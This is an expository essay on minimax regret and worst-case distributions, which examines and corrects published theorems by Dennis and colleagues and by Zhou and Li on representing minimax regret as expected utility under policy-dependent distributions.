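Reporting x itself has an expected penalty of 1 whatever θ is. If the adversary draws θ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, the best reply is to shrink x towards 0, which has an expected penalty of v/(1 + v). That is 1/2 for v = 1, 10/11 for v = 10 and 100/101 for v = 100. The adversary can get as close to 1 as they like by increasing v, so both values are 1. But no distribution reaches 1, and Delatte lists this problem among those known to have no worst-case prior.

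Reporting x, which is a minimax policy, therefore doesn't maximise expected utility under any distribution. If some distribution supported it, the smallest achievable expected penalty under that distribution would be 1, so it would be a worst-case distribution, and none exists. The test for finite problems also fails here, because no distribution supports x even though no other estimator has a lower expected penalty under every θ.

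Delatte gives weaker conditions for a worst-case distribution to exist. They concern a sequence of distributions under which the smallest achievable expected loss approaches the highest value the adversary can force. Some subsequence must converge to a distribution the adversary may use, and the smallest achievable expected loss must not drop in the limit. In the measurement problem, the sequence of ever wider normal distributions doesn't converge to a distribution, because the probability of every bounded interval goes to zero.

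Restricting the adversary can prevent this. A worst-case distribution exists if θ must lie in a bounded interval, or if the adversary must keep the average size of θ, or of some power of it, below a fixed limit. Delatte proves that one also exists when θ is exactly zero with some fixed probability and can otherwise be anything, for any penalty equal to the error raised to a power of at least 1. This extends an earlier result for squared error. Probability can still escape to infinity in these problems, but that doesn't help the adversary, because a very large θ is easy to tell apart from zero.

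Of these restrictions, confining θ to an interval only rules out some parameters, so the problem is still one of minimax regret. Limits on averages or on the probability of zero are assumptions about how likely different parameters are, and minimax regret was meant to avoid assumptions of that kind.

#### Generalised probabilities

One can also allow the adversary a wider class of distributions. Duanmu and colleagues do this with nonstandard analysis, a technique from mathematical logic that adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the ordinary ones. They prove that if the adversary may use distributions built from these numbers, the two values agree in every statistical decision problem in which the chooser can randomise. The result holds without assuming compactness or continuity, and a worst-case distribution of this kind exists whenever the minimax value is finite.

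The proof starts from the same hyperplane argument as the finite test. For any finite set of procedures and any number below the minimax value, the argument gives an ordinary distribution under which every procedure in the set has an expected loss above that number. Saturation, a principle of nonstandard analysis, then gives a single generalised distribution under which every procedure has an expected loss above all such numbers.

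In the larger-number game, the adversary can now put all the probability on an infinitely large number. Any ordinary number the chooser names is smaller, so the chooser's regret is 2. In the measurement problem, the adversary can use a normal distribution with an infinitely large variance v. The smallest expected penalty is then 1 − 1/(1 + v), which is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount.

Duanmu and colleagues also prove that every minimax procedure is within an infinitely small amount of a best reply to such a distribution, provided the minimax value is finite. The policy of reporting x therefore maximises expected utility in a weak sense, but so do some policies that are not minimax. One such policy reports 0 when x is between −1 and 1, and otherwise reports x. With an infinitely large variance, the chance that x falls in that interval is infinitely small, so this policy is also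 within an infinitely small amount of the best reply. It is not minimax because its expected penalty is above 1 when θ is 2.

A less exotic change is to require only finite additivity. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite list of events. A finitely additive distribution has to satisfy this only for finite lists, so it can give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one. Any number the chooser names is then too small with probability one. Duanmu and colleagues prove that the two values agree for all bounded losses if the adversary may use such distributions. Hable (2007), in *Data-Based Decisions under Imprecise Probability and Least Favorable Models*, remarks that compactness "comes for free" once one drops the requirement for infinite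 lists.

Someone who wants a representation in Savage's sense has no obvious reason to object to this change, because his 1954 theorem also guarantees only finitely additive probabilities.

### Trials with several treatments

In some medical and policy trials, the parameter can take infinitely many values, yet a fixed distribution identifies the minimax-regret policy exactly, without randomization. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, studies a single trial that compares J treatments, or arms. The parameter θ is the list of the arms' true average rewards, each between −B and B for some large number B. The chooser sees one noisy estimate of each average and then picks an arm. Regret is the best arm's true average minus the chosen arm's true average, averaged over the noise in the estimates.

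The parameter set is compact, and Joo proves that expected regret is continuous in θ, so a worst-case distribution exists. The adversary needs only J of the infinitely many possible lists of averages, one for each arm, in which that arm is the best. Each has positive probability. If the chooser never picked some arm, the adversary could make that arm very good and cause a large regret.

The best reply is to pick the arm with the highest expected average, given the data and the worst-case distribution. If π_k is the probability of the k-th list, p_k(x) the probability density of the data x under it, and θ_ik the average reward of arm i in it, the chooser picks the arm i with the highest score

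π_1 p_1(x) θ_i1 + … + π_J p_J(x) θ_iJ.

With normally distributed estimates, the probability that two arms tie for the highest score is zero. The best reply is therefore unique, except on data that occur with probability zero, so it is the only minimax-regret policy.

Noise in the estimates replaces explicit randomization. The estimates vary from one trial to the next, so even a deterministic rule picks each arm with some probability in every environment, and the adversary has to choose θ without knowing what the estimates will be.

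Suppose a chooser compares two arms and picks the one with the higher estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimated difference between the arms, and let g be the size of the true difference. The expected regret is g times the probability of picking the worse arm. It is small when g is small, because the arms are nearly equal, and also when g is large, because the chooser rarely picks the worse arm. It is highest at about g = 0.75σ, where the chooser picks the worse arm about 23% of the time and the expected regret is about 0.17σ.

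Suppose the adversary gives probability one half to each arm being better by 0.75σ. Picking the arm with the higher estimate is the best reply to this distribution, and its expected regret is 0.17σ, which equals its maximum regret. By Wald's check, the policy is minimax and the distribution is worst-case.

Joo confirms that picking the winner is the minimax-regret rule for two arms, even if one arm's results are much noisier than the other's. With three or more arms and unequal noise, the minimax-regret rule instead requires stronger evidence to pick a noisier arm.

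The worst-case distribution isn't unique here, because adding the same amount to every arm's average in all J lists doesn't change any of the regrets.

The worst-case distribution also depends on the size of the trial. Joo proves that, with normal estimates and n times as many observations, the J probabilities can stay the same while all the averages in the lists are divided by √n. In the two-arm case, quadrupling the number of patients halves σ, and so halves the difference between treatments that the worst-case distribution assumes. This would be odd if the distribution described someone's beliefs about the treatments, since enrolling more patients doesn't make the treatments more alike.

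## The case for a distribution that depends on the policy

The steady policy, which always earns 75, has the smallest maximum regret of the six policies, but under any single distribution over the five environments, at least one rival has a higher expected payoff. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by giving each policy its own distribution. The steady policy's expected payoff is 75 under any distribution. If each rival's distribution puts probability 2/5 on the one environment where that rival earns nothing, the rival's expected payoff is only 60, so the steady policy ranks first.

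In general, a rule Λ assigns every policy π a distribution Λ(π) over the environment parameters. A policy's value is its expected payoff under its own distribution,

V(π) = E_Λ(π)[U(π, θ)],

and the chooser takes the policy with the highest value. If Λ(π) is the same for every policy, this is ordinary expected utility.

Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, argues that people constantly give each other information that depends on what the listener plans to do. Letting probabilities depend on one's plans is therefore less odd than it may seem. His example is a friend whose car has broken down and who overrates his ability to repair it. If you explain why his plan would fail, he will think of another. It is easier to tell him "you will be unable to fix the engine", which covers every plan he might come up with. Dennis calls this a self-referential claim because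 its truth depends on both the world and the listener's strategy.

Maximin corresponds to the claim that "the world is one of the worst for your policy". Dennis thinks AI designers may need such claims because the alternative is to write down a realistic distribution, which can be very hard. In chess, any simple model of the opponent plays badly, so a program designed to beat it needn't play well. Maximizing the worst-case result doesn't require a model of the opponent.

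On one of the two readings Dennis considers, the claim applies to every strategy the agent might adopt. The agent then evaluates each strategy σ under a corresponding belief B(σ) and picks the strategy with the highest U(σ, B(σ)), which has the same form as V(π).

### Familiar rules in this form

If Λ(π) is the uniform distribution for every policy, the chooser follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. If Λ(π) puts all the probability on the parameter where π has its worst payoff, V(π) is that worst payoff, and the chooser follows maximin. Dennis and colleagues match the first rule to training software agents in environments drawn uniformly at random, and the second to training them in environments that an adversary designs to minimize the agent's score.

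In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that lies between the worst case and the best. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes a chooser who fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by α times its worst payoff plus 1 − α times its best. In terms of Λ, each policy's distribution puts probability α on the parameter worst for that policy and 1 − α on the parameter best for it. A scores 10(1 − α) and B scores 8 − 6α, so A scores higher when α is below 1/2.

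A policy-dependent distribution can also make a randomised policy the only optimal one, which a fixed distribution cannot do. In the earlier problem of guessing between two outcomes, suppose a right guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the outcome is always the one that is worse for the chosen lottery over guesses. A fair coin toss then has an expected score of 1/2, while guessing one outcome with probability 0.7 has an expected score of only 0.3.

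### Why the regret-maximising parameter is not enough

Since maximin puts all the probability on the parameter with the worst payoff, one might expect minimax regret to put it all on the parameter with the largest regret. This doesn't work, because V(π) is an expected payoff, not an expected regret. If θ_π is the parameter where π has its largest regret, then

V(π) = U(π, θ_π) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ_π) − R(π, θ_π).

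The last term is the policy's maximum regret, and the term before it is the best payoff available under θ_π. With a fixed distribution, the expected best payoff is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Here it can differ between policies because θ_π depends on the policy.

| Policy | Parameter with the largest regret | Best payoff there | Maximum regret | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
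| A | θ1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | θ2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B | θ3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A's regret is equally large under θ1 and θ2, so the adversary can pick either. A ranks above B if the adversary picks θ2 and below B if it picks θ1.

Requiring the adversary to break ties in the policy's favour helps only when there is a tie. Suppose B's payoff under θ1 were 2.1 instead of 2. A's regret would then be largest under θ1 alone, so A's value would be 0 and B's would still be 5. Minimax regret would still pick A, because A's maximum regret would be 2.1 and B's would be 5.

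*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an identity that shows the same for distributions in general. A policy's expected regret is the sum of its shortfall from the best achievable expected payoff and an "irreducible" regret, the value of learning θ. The best expected payoff and the irreducible regret both depend on the distribution, so two policies evaluated under different distributions can have the same expected payoff but very different expected regrets.

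The simple construction does work when the best available payoff is the same in every environment, as in the guessing problem. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so minimax regret is equivalent to maximin.

Letting the distribution depend on the policy is also harmless in training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes the usual aim of automatic environment design as finding the levels where the current agent's regret is largest. Within one level, the best achievable score is fixed, so each extra point the agent earns lowers its regret by a point. A problem arises only when comparing the scores of policies that faced different levels. For minimax regret, Dennis and colleagues therefore combine the regret-maximising parameter with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy.

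### Which rankings have a representation

Before constructing that distribution, Dennis and colleagues prove a general theorem about when a suitable Λ exists. It uses a condition they call total domination. One policy totally dominates another if its worst payoff over all θ is higher than the other's best. A policy that always earned between 11 and 12 would totally dominate both A and B.

This is much stricter than being better in every environment. Adding 1 to each of A's payoffs gives a policy that beats A under every parameter but doesn't totally dominate A, because the new policy gets 1 under θ1 while A gets 10 under θ3.

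The theorem concerns rankings of deterministic policies, with ties allowed, when there are finitely many policies and parameters. It says that some Λ reproduces a ranking if and only if the ranking meets two conditions:

- it places a policy below any policy that totally dominates it;
- it ties any two policies that are certain to give the same payoff.

Both conditions are necessary because an average lies between its smallest and largest terms. If π′ totally dominates π, then the best payoff of π is less than the worst payoff of π′, so V(π) < V(π′). If two policies both earn 7 in every environment, both have a value of 7.

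To show that the conditions are sufficient, Dennis and colleagues use the freedom to choose each Λ(π) separately. By dividing the probability between a policy's worst parameter and its best one, the adversary can give the policy any value v in its payoff range. The best parameter needs probability

(v − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

The remaining step of the proof is to choose one value from each policy's payoff range so that the values follow the policies' ranking, starting with the lowest-ranked policy and working upwards. Each value must be above those already chosen and below the best payoff of every higher-ranked policy, so that a higher value is still available for each of those policies. For example, the steady policy can only have a value of 75, so each of its rivals must have a value below 75.

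The same procedure works for A, B and the compromise policy M from earlier. Minimax regret ranks them B, A, M from lowest to highest.

| Policy | Payoffs | Maximum regret | Λ(π) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 8, 5 | 5 | 2/3 on θ1, 1/3 on θ2 | 4 |
| A | 0, 6, 10 | 2 | 1/2 on θ1, 1/2 on θ3 | 5 |
| M | 1, 7, 9 | 1 | 3/8 on θ1, 5/8 on θ3 | 6 |

The values 4, 5 and 6 are arbitrary. All three payoff ranges include every number from 2 to 8, so other distributions could produce any other ranking of the three policies. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn from the theorem about minimax regret in particular. Dennis and colleagues present this generality as a strength. They know of no seriously considered decision rule that ignores total domination, and they conclude that choosing a decision rule and choosing Λ are the same problem.

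### When payoff ranges touch

The theorem is not quite right as stated. Suppose policy X earns 0 under θ1 and 1 under θ2, while policy Y earns 1 and 2. A ranking that puts X above Y satisfies both conditions. Y doesn't totally dominate X, because Y's worst payoff only equals X's best, and neither policy has a certain payoff. But V(X) is at most 1 and V(Y) is at least 1, so no Λ makes V(X) greater than V(Y).

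The proof fails at the step meant to ensure that higher-ranked policies can be given higher expected payoffs. This step requires the worst payoff of the lower-ranked policy to be strictly less than the best payoff of the higher-ranked one, but respecting total domination guarantees only that it is no greater. Dennis repeats the theorem and its proof in his thesis with the same gap.

The gap is easy to close by strengthening the conditions. A ranking has a representation exactly when

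- each policy's best payoff is strictly higher than the worst payoff of every policy ranked below it, and
- no policy totally dominates one it is tied with.

Both conditions are necessary because of the limits on V(π). They are also sufficient. In any group of tied policies, none totally dominates another, so the highest of their worst payoffs is no greater than the lowest of their best payoffs, and their ranges share at least one number. We can go up the ranking and give each group the lowest number its members share, or a number slightly above the previous group's value if that number isn't higher. The strict inequality guarantees room for this, and because there are finitely many groups, the steps can be made small enough.

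Minimax regret meets these stronger conditions. If the best payoff of π is no higher than the worst payoff of π′, then π′ does at least as well as π in every environment. Its maximum regret is therefore no higher, so minimax regret doesn't rank π above π′. If π′ totally dominates π, it has strictly less regret in every environment, so minimax regret can't tie the two. On any finite menu of deterministic policies, some Λ therefore reproduces the whole ranking by maximum regret, including the ties.

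When the payoff ranges of two policies meet at only one point, the adversary can have no choice about the distribution. For example, suppose three policies have payoffs of (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 5) under θ1 and θ2. The first two both have a maximum regret of 4, so they must have the same expected payoff. The second policy's expected payoff is always 1, and the first can match it only if its distribution puts all the probability on θ2.

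### A similar result in economics

The proof by Dennis and colleagues needs a finite list of policies, so it doesn't cover lotteries. Economists who study ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, have a related theorem that does. In *Rational preferences under ambiguity* (2011), Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues start from a ranking of all options, including mixtures. They assume monotonicity, which means that if one option is at least as good as another in every state, it ranks at least as high. This rules out putting X above Y. They also assume the usual independence condition for lotteries with known probabilities, and a continuity condition. Continuity means that if f is better than g and g is better than h, then f mixed with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and h mixed with a small enough chance of f is still worse than g.

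From such a ranking they derive a set of "relevant priors". An option f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every one of these distributions exactly when mixing both with the same third option, in any proportion, never reverses the preference for f. The value of an option always lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over this set. One can therefore write it in Hurwicz's form, with an α(f) that may differ from option to option:

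value of f = α(f) × lowest expected utility + (1 − α(f)) × highest expected utility.

This is an expected utility under a distribution that depends on f, namely a mixture of the relevant priors that are worst and best for f.

The economists' coefficients are more restricted than Λ, however. An earlier theorem by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, also gives each option its own coefficient between 0 and 1. Under its stronger assumptions, two options must have the same coefficient if the relevant priors rank in the same order for both, from least to most favourable. Under the weaker assumptions of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the coefficients must be equal only if both options have the same expected utility under every relevant prior. Dennis and colleagues put no such restriction on Λ, so two policies with identical, uncertain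 payoffs could have different distributions and different values.

Both theorems derive the probabilities from an existing ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues calculate α(f) from the value that f already has, and Dennis and colleagues need the ranking of policies before they can assign the values V(π). For minimax regret, getting that ranking requires calculating every policy's maximum regret, which isn't necessary for finding a fixed worst-case distribution.

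## Constructing the policy-dependent distribution and normalising its weights

The theorem on rankings guarantees that some Λ reproduces minimax regret, but the policies' values can be any numbers in the right order. In an appendix, Dennis and colleagues give a formula for calculating each policy's distribution from its maximum regret. The idea is sound, but the formula must be scaled carefully and fails on some menus. A later version by other authors produces negative probabilities. A mixture of just two parameters achieves the same result without these problems.

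Here r is a policy's maximum regret, θ_π is a parameter where the policy has that regret, and u is the policy's payoff there. If several parameters tie, Dennis and colleagues take the one with the highest payoff. Policy A has r = 2, θ_π = θ2 and u = 6, and policy B has r = 5, θ_π = θ3 and u = 5.

### Starting from a common value

Putting all the probability on θ_π fails because the policy's value then also depends on the best payoff available in that environment. To remove this dependence, Dennis and colleagues first give each policy a baseline distribution D(π) under which every policy has the same expected payoff, C. They then shift probability so that each policy's expected payoff falls by an amount proportional to its maximum regret.

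C must lie in every policy's payoff range, because an expected payoff can't fall outside it. A's payoffs run from 0 to 10 and B's from 2 to 8, so C can be anything from 2 to 8. If C is 7, A's baseline could give the three parameters probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and B's could give them 1/12, 3/4 and 1/6.

The payoff ranges have a number in common if no policy on the menu weakly totally dominates another, that is, if no policy's worst payoff is at least as high as another's best. The lowest of the best payoffs is then at least as high as the highest of the worst payoffs, as with the tied policies earlier, so any number between these two is in every range.

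Totally dominated policies can't reach this value because all their payoffs are below C. Dennis and colleagues give them a uniform baseline, which leaves their expected payoff below C. If a policy is only weakly totally dominated, its baseline puts all the probability on θ_π.

### Lowering the value in proportion to regret

The policy's distribution is a mixture. It puts a weight w on θ_π and spreads the remaining 1 − w according to the baseline, where

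w = kr / (C − u)

and k is a positive number, the same for every policy. The policy's expected payoff is then

V(π) = wu + (1 − w)C = C − w(C − u) = C − kr.

Since C and k are the same for all policies, the policy with the smallest maximum regret has the highest value. Dennis and colleagues write the weight as c/v, where v is u − C and c is the negative of the maximum regret, "normalized" to keep the weight within bounds. In the notation used here, c is −kr, so the value is C + c.

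With C = 7 and k = 0.4, the two policies have these distributions:

| Policy | Baseline | Weight on θ_π | Λ(π) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8 on θ2 | 0.02, 0.9, 0.08 | 6.2 |
| B | 1/12, 3/4, 1/6 | 1 on θ3 | 0, 0, 1 | 5 |

A's value is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 below C and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2 below C, so A correctly ranks first.

A's payoff at θ_π is 1 below C, while B's is 2 below, so moving a given amount of probability from the baseline to θ_π lowers A's expected payoff by half as much as B's. A therefore needs a larger weight per unit of regret than B, and dividing by C − u provides it.

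The derivation does not require θ_π to be the parameter where the policy's regret is largest. Any parameter where the policy's payoff differs from C would work, provided the weight is adjusted to match. For example, A's expected payoff has to fall by 0.8, and its payoff under θ1 is 7 below C, so a weight of 0.8/7 on θ1 also gives A a value of 6.2. The formula is therefore less adversarial than it looks, because maximum regret determines how far the value has to fall, but the extra probability need not go to the parameter that causes the regret.

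Dennis and colleagues describe their training method as an approximation of this Λ, but its adversary only searches for environments where the agent's regret is high. It doesn't use a baseline, common value or scale.

### Why every policy needs the same scale

The normalisation must scale every policy's regret by the same k, since using a separate k for each policy would break the construction. Suppose A keeps k = 0.4 but B uses k = 0.1. B's weight on θ3 is then 0.25, which is a valid probability, but B's value rises to 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. This is above A's 6.2, so the chooser takes B even though B has the larger maximum regret.

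The last steps of the published proof go from maximising C + c to minimising maximum regret. They are valid only if c is the same decreasing function of maximum regret for every policy. Using one scale k is the simplest way to ensure this.

The common scale k must be small enough that no policy's weight exceeds 1. With C = 7, A's weight is 2k and B's is 2.5k, so B's weight limits k to at most 0.4. Any smaller positive k gives the same ranking with smaller gaps between the values. For k = 0.04, the values are 6.92 and 6.8. On a finite menu, a small enough k exists whenever every policy's u differs from C and every baseline gives positive probability to every parameter.

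### Weights below zero

The weights range from −s to 1, where s is a positive number such that every baseline gives θ_π a probability of at least s. The paper's appendix gives this range, but a table in the main text incorrectly gives it as 0 to 1, and Dennis repeats the error in his thesis.

The sign of the weight depends on C − u. If the policy's payoff at θ_π is below C, extra probability there lowers its expected payoff, and the weight is positive. If the payoff is above C, extra probability would raise the expected payoff, so the construction has to take probability away from θ_π, and the weight is negative.

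With C = 4 and k = 0.05, both weights are negative:

| Policy | Baseline | Weight on θ_π | Λ(π) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −0.05 on θ2 | 0.525, 0.2125, 0.2625 | 3.9 |
| B | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | −0.25 on θ3 | 5/8, 5/24, 1/6 | 3.75 |

For B, the calculation multiplies the baseline by 1.25 and then subtracts 0.25 from the probability of θ3. The final probabilities are all positive because the baseline probability of θ3 is large enough. In general, if the baseline probability of θ_π is d and the weight is −t, the final probability is (1 + t)d − t, which is not negative as long as t is at most d/(1 − d). Since d/(1 − d) is larger than d, and d is at least s, any t no larger than s meets this condition.

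In the example, s is 1/4, which limits k to 0.05. The exact condition allows k up to 0.1, where B's probability for θ3 reaches zero. At k = 1, B's three "probabilities" would be 3, 1 and −3, and its value would be −1. Changing the baseline wouldn't help, because B's payoff is never below 2, so no distribution can give it an expected payoff of −1.

In the example, choosing C = 7 instead of 4 avoids negative weights, but this isn't always possible. Suppose the menu also includes a policy N with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3. N never has the best payoff, so the regrets of A and B stay the same. N's largest regret is 7, under θ3, where its payoff is also highest. N's expected payoff can't be above 3, so neither can C. The payoffs of A, B and N at their regret-maximising parameters are 6, 5 and 3, so no permissible C is above any of them. The weights must therefore be negative, and a version of the construction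 restricted to weights between 0 and 1 would fail.

Policy N does worse than B in every environment, but it still restricts the distributions assigned to all the other policies, because the construction must use the same C for the whole menu.

### When the regret-maximising payoff equals C

The weight formula divides by C − u, so it is undefined when u equals C. Dennis and colleagues remark that in this case the baseline already puts all its probability on θ_π, so the weight can be any number from 0 to 1 without affecting Λ(π). The weight indeed makes no difference to the policy's value, but this is a problem because the value stays at C however large the policy's maximum regret is.

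If C = 5, which is B's payoff under θ3, then every mixture of B's baseline with θ3 has an expected payoff of 5, so B's value is 5. A's value is 5 − 2k, which is lower for any positive k, so the chooser picks B. The remark about the baseline isn't quite right either, because under the paper's construction a baseline puts all its weight on θ_π only when C is the policy's highest or lowest payoff. B's payoffs are 2, 8 and 5, so C is neither, and B's baseline could be uniform because the three payoffs average 5.

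For A and B alone, choosing a C other than 5 or 6 solves the problem. But some menus leave no choice of C. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a safe policy S, which yields 4 in every environment.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Payoff of B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Payoff of S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Best payoff | 4 | 8 | 10 | |

No policy here weakly totally dominates another. S's expected payoff is 4 under any distribution, so C must be 4. The values are then 4 − 4k for A, 4 − 5k for B and 4 for S. For any positive k, the construction picks S, which has the largest maximum regret of the three. The theorem as Dennis and colleagues state it is therefore false for this menu, although a suitable Λ exists.

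One can repair the construction here by exempting S from the common baseline value, so that it keeps its value of 4, and choosing C to suit A and B. With C = 7 and k = 0.4, the values are 5.4 for A, 5 for B and 4 for S, which is the right order. But one then has to check that S is ranked correctly for the chosen C and k, because the formula alone no longer guarantees the correct ranking.

The steady policy always earns 75, which forces C to be 75 in the same way. This does no harm in that example because the steady policy is the minimax-regret policy and should have the highest value. Each rival's baseline puts probability 1/4 on the environment where the rival earns nothing. With k = 0.15, the rival's weight on that environment is 0.2, which raises the total probability there to 2/5 and lowers the rival's value to 60. These are the distributions used earlier to rank the steady policy first.

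#### Weakly totally dominated policies

Menus in which policies' payoff ranges touch also need a special choice of C. For example, three policies with payoffs of (0, 1), (2, 1) and (−3, 5) under two parameters have maximum regrets of 4, 4 and 5, so the first two are both minimax-regret policies. The second weakly totally dominates the first, because its worst payoff equals the first policy's best payoff of 1.

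The first policy's baseline puts all its weight on θ2, which gives the policy a value of 1. In the proof by Dennis and colleagues, C is the payoff at which the ranges touch, which is also 1. The second policy's payoff at its regret-maximising parameter is 1, so its value is 1 and the two policies tie, as they should. The third policy's value is 1 − 5k.

But the payoff ranges of the second and third policies overlap from 1 to 2. If we chose C = 1.5, the second policy's value would be 1.5 − 4k, which equals 1 only if k = 1/8. For any smaller k, the second policy would rank above the first, and the construction would return only one of the two minimax-regret policies.

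### Infinite menus

Dennis and colleagues assume a finite problem. This assumption matters even with finitely many parameters, because an infinite set of policies may have no common scale.

Allowing lotteries over A and B already rules out C = 7. A lottery that plays A with probability 2/5 has its largest expected regret, 3, under θ3, where its expected payoff is exactly 7. Its value is therefore 7 for any k, which exceeds the minimax-regret lottery's value of 7 − 10k/7. Lotteries close to this one are also a problem, because their payoffs under θ3 are so close to 7 that they need enormous weights. C = 4 avoids this because every lottery over A and B has an expected payoff of at least 5 at its regret-maximising parameter, so C − u never gets close to zero.

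For lotteries over the five rivals of the steady policy, no choice of C works. The lottery that gives each rival probability 1/5 has an expected payoff of 80 in every environment, so C has to be 80. Now consider a lottery that gives one rival a slightly higher probability, 1/5 + ε, and the others slightly less. Its largest expected regret is 20 + 100ε, and its expected payoff at that point is 80 − 100ε. The required weight is

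k(20 + 100ε) / 100ε.

The weight is at most 1 only if k is at most 100ε/(20 + 100ε). This bound shrinks to zero with ε, so no positive k works for every lottery. The problem comes from requiring the expected payoff to equal C − kr. A lottery close to the equal one has payoffs close to 80 in every environment, so no distribution can bring its expected payoff down to about 80 − 20k.

### A version without the scale

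*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) adapts the construction to inverse reinforcement learning. There, a program observes an expert and infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. Many reward functions may fit the same observations, and the best-fitting one may reward the wrong thing. Zhou and Li therefore keep a set of candidates under which the expert does well, and train a policy to minimise its maximum regret over that set. Each candidate reward function serves as an environment parameter.

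They state that the resulting policy also maximises a payoff under "mixed reward functions". The weight on the regret-maximising reward function is

w = r / (C − u).

This is the weight from before with k fixed at 1. They set C to the maximin payoff, the highest payoff that any single policy can guarantee. (They define it over policies that no other policy weakly totally dominates, which doesn't affect the argument here.)

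With this choice, the weight cannot lie strictly between 0 and 1. That would require C − u > r, or equivalently C > u + r. But u + r is the best payoff available under θ_π, since the policy gets u there and falls short of the best by r. That best payoff is at least C, because some policy guarantees at least C in every environment. The weight is therefore zero or negative when u > C, and at least 1 when u < C. When the weight is above 1, the weight on the baseline is negative.

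In the running example, B guarantees 2 and A guarantees only 0, so C is 2.

| Policy | u | r | Weight on θ_π | Weight on the baseline | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | −5/3 | 8/3 | −3 |

For A, a suitable baseline cancels the negative weight. If the baseline gives θ1 probability 2/3 and θ2 probability 1/3, multiplying it by 3/2 and subtracting 1/2 from θ2 leaves all the probability on θ1, where A earns 0. For B, the only baseline with an expected payoff of 2 puts all its probability on θ1. The resulting weights are 8/3 on θ1 and −5/3 on θ3, which aren't probabilities. No distribution can give B its value of −3 as an expected payoff, because B's payoffs lie between 2 and 8.

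The algebra is still correct for A and B. Each value is C − r, so maximising it minimises maximum regret. Zhou and Li call the weighted sum an affine combination, as they did in *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. The weights in an affine combination add up to one but may be negative, whereas an expectation also requires them to be non-negative. The formula therefore rewrites minimax regret as maximising a weighted sum of payoffs that is not an expected utility. Zhou and Li's training procedure doesn't depend on this formula because it searches directly for high-regret reward functions.

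The formula in the main text of their paper also differs from the one they prove in the appendix. In the main text, the coefficient on the baseline changes with the reward function drawn from it. The proof uses one coefficient for the whole baseline, calculated at the regret-maximising reward function, and only this version gives C − r.

Fixing C at the maximin payoff also makes division by zero harder to avoid. Zhou and Li assume that no policy has the same payoff under every reward function, which excludes policies like S but still allows a maximin policy whose worst payoff occurs where its regret is largest. Suppose F has payoffs of 4 under one parameter and 3 under another, while G has payoffs of 2 and 10. The maximum regret is 7 for F and 2 for G, so minimax regret selects G. The maximin payoff is 3, which is also F's payoff at its regret-maximising parameter. F's value therefore stays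 at 3, while G's is 3 − 2 = 1, so the formula selects F. This can't be corrected while C is fixed.

### A mixture of two parameters

With a scale of 1, the values of A and B can still lie within their payoff ranges. A's value would be C − 2, which must lie between 0 and 10, and B's would be C − 5, which must lie between 2 and 8, so the constant C can be anywhere from 7 to 12. The maximin payoff of 2 is too low, but the highest payoff in the table, 10, is within this range. The highest payoff works as the constant on any finite menu, and it leads to a construction that needs no baseline or scale.

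Let H be the highest payoff that any policy on the menu gets in any environment, and let θ+ be a parameter where some policy gets H. We want a distribution under which the policy's expected payoff is H − r.

The policy has its maximum regret, r, at θ_π, so its payoff there is the best available payoff minus r. That best payoff is at most H, so the policy's payoff is at most H − r. At θ+, the best payoff is H and the policy's regret is at most r, so its payoff is at least H − r. The target, H − r, therefore lies between the two payoffs, and some mixture of θ_π and θ+ gives the policy exactly this expected payoff.

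To find the mixture, we need the distance from the target to each payoff:

- a = H minus the best payoff under θ_π, which is how far the policy's payoff at θ_π is below the target;
- b = r minus the policy's regret under θ+, which is how far its payoff at θ+ is above the target.

Let Λ(π) put probability b/(a + b) on θ_π and a/(a + b) on θ+. The expected payoff is

(b(H − r − a) + a(H − r + b)) / (a + b) = H − r,

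because the terms in ab cancel. If a and b are both zero, the policy's payoff is H − r at both parameters and any mixture of them will do.

In the running example, H is 10 and θ+ is θ3. The table includes M, the compromise policy with payoffs of 1, 7 and 9. It lists A twice because A's regret is equally large under θ1 and θ2.

| Policy | θ_π | Payoff at θ_π | Payoff at θ3 | a | b | Probability of θ_π | V(π) |
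|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | θ1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A | θ1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1/5 | 8 |
| A | θ2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 8 |
| B | θ3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Putting all the probability on A's regret-maximising parameter gave A a value of 0 or 6, depending on how the adversary broke the tie. Here the value is 8 either way. If the adversary picks θ1, where A's payoff is lower, the formula offsets this by giving θ1 less probability.

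Each value is 10 minus the policy's maximum regret, so two policies differ in value by exactly as much as they differ in maximum regret. The construction therefore reproduces the whole ranking, including ties and policies that another policy totally or weakly totally dominates.

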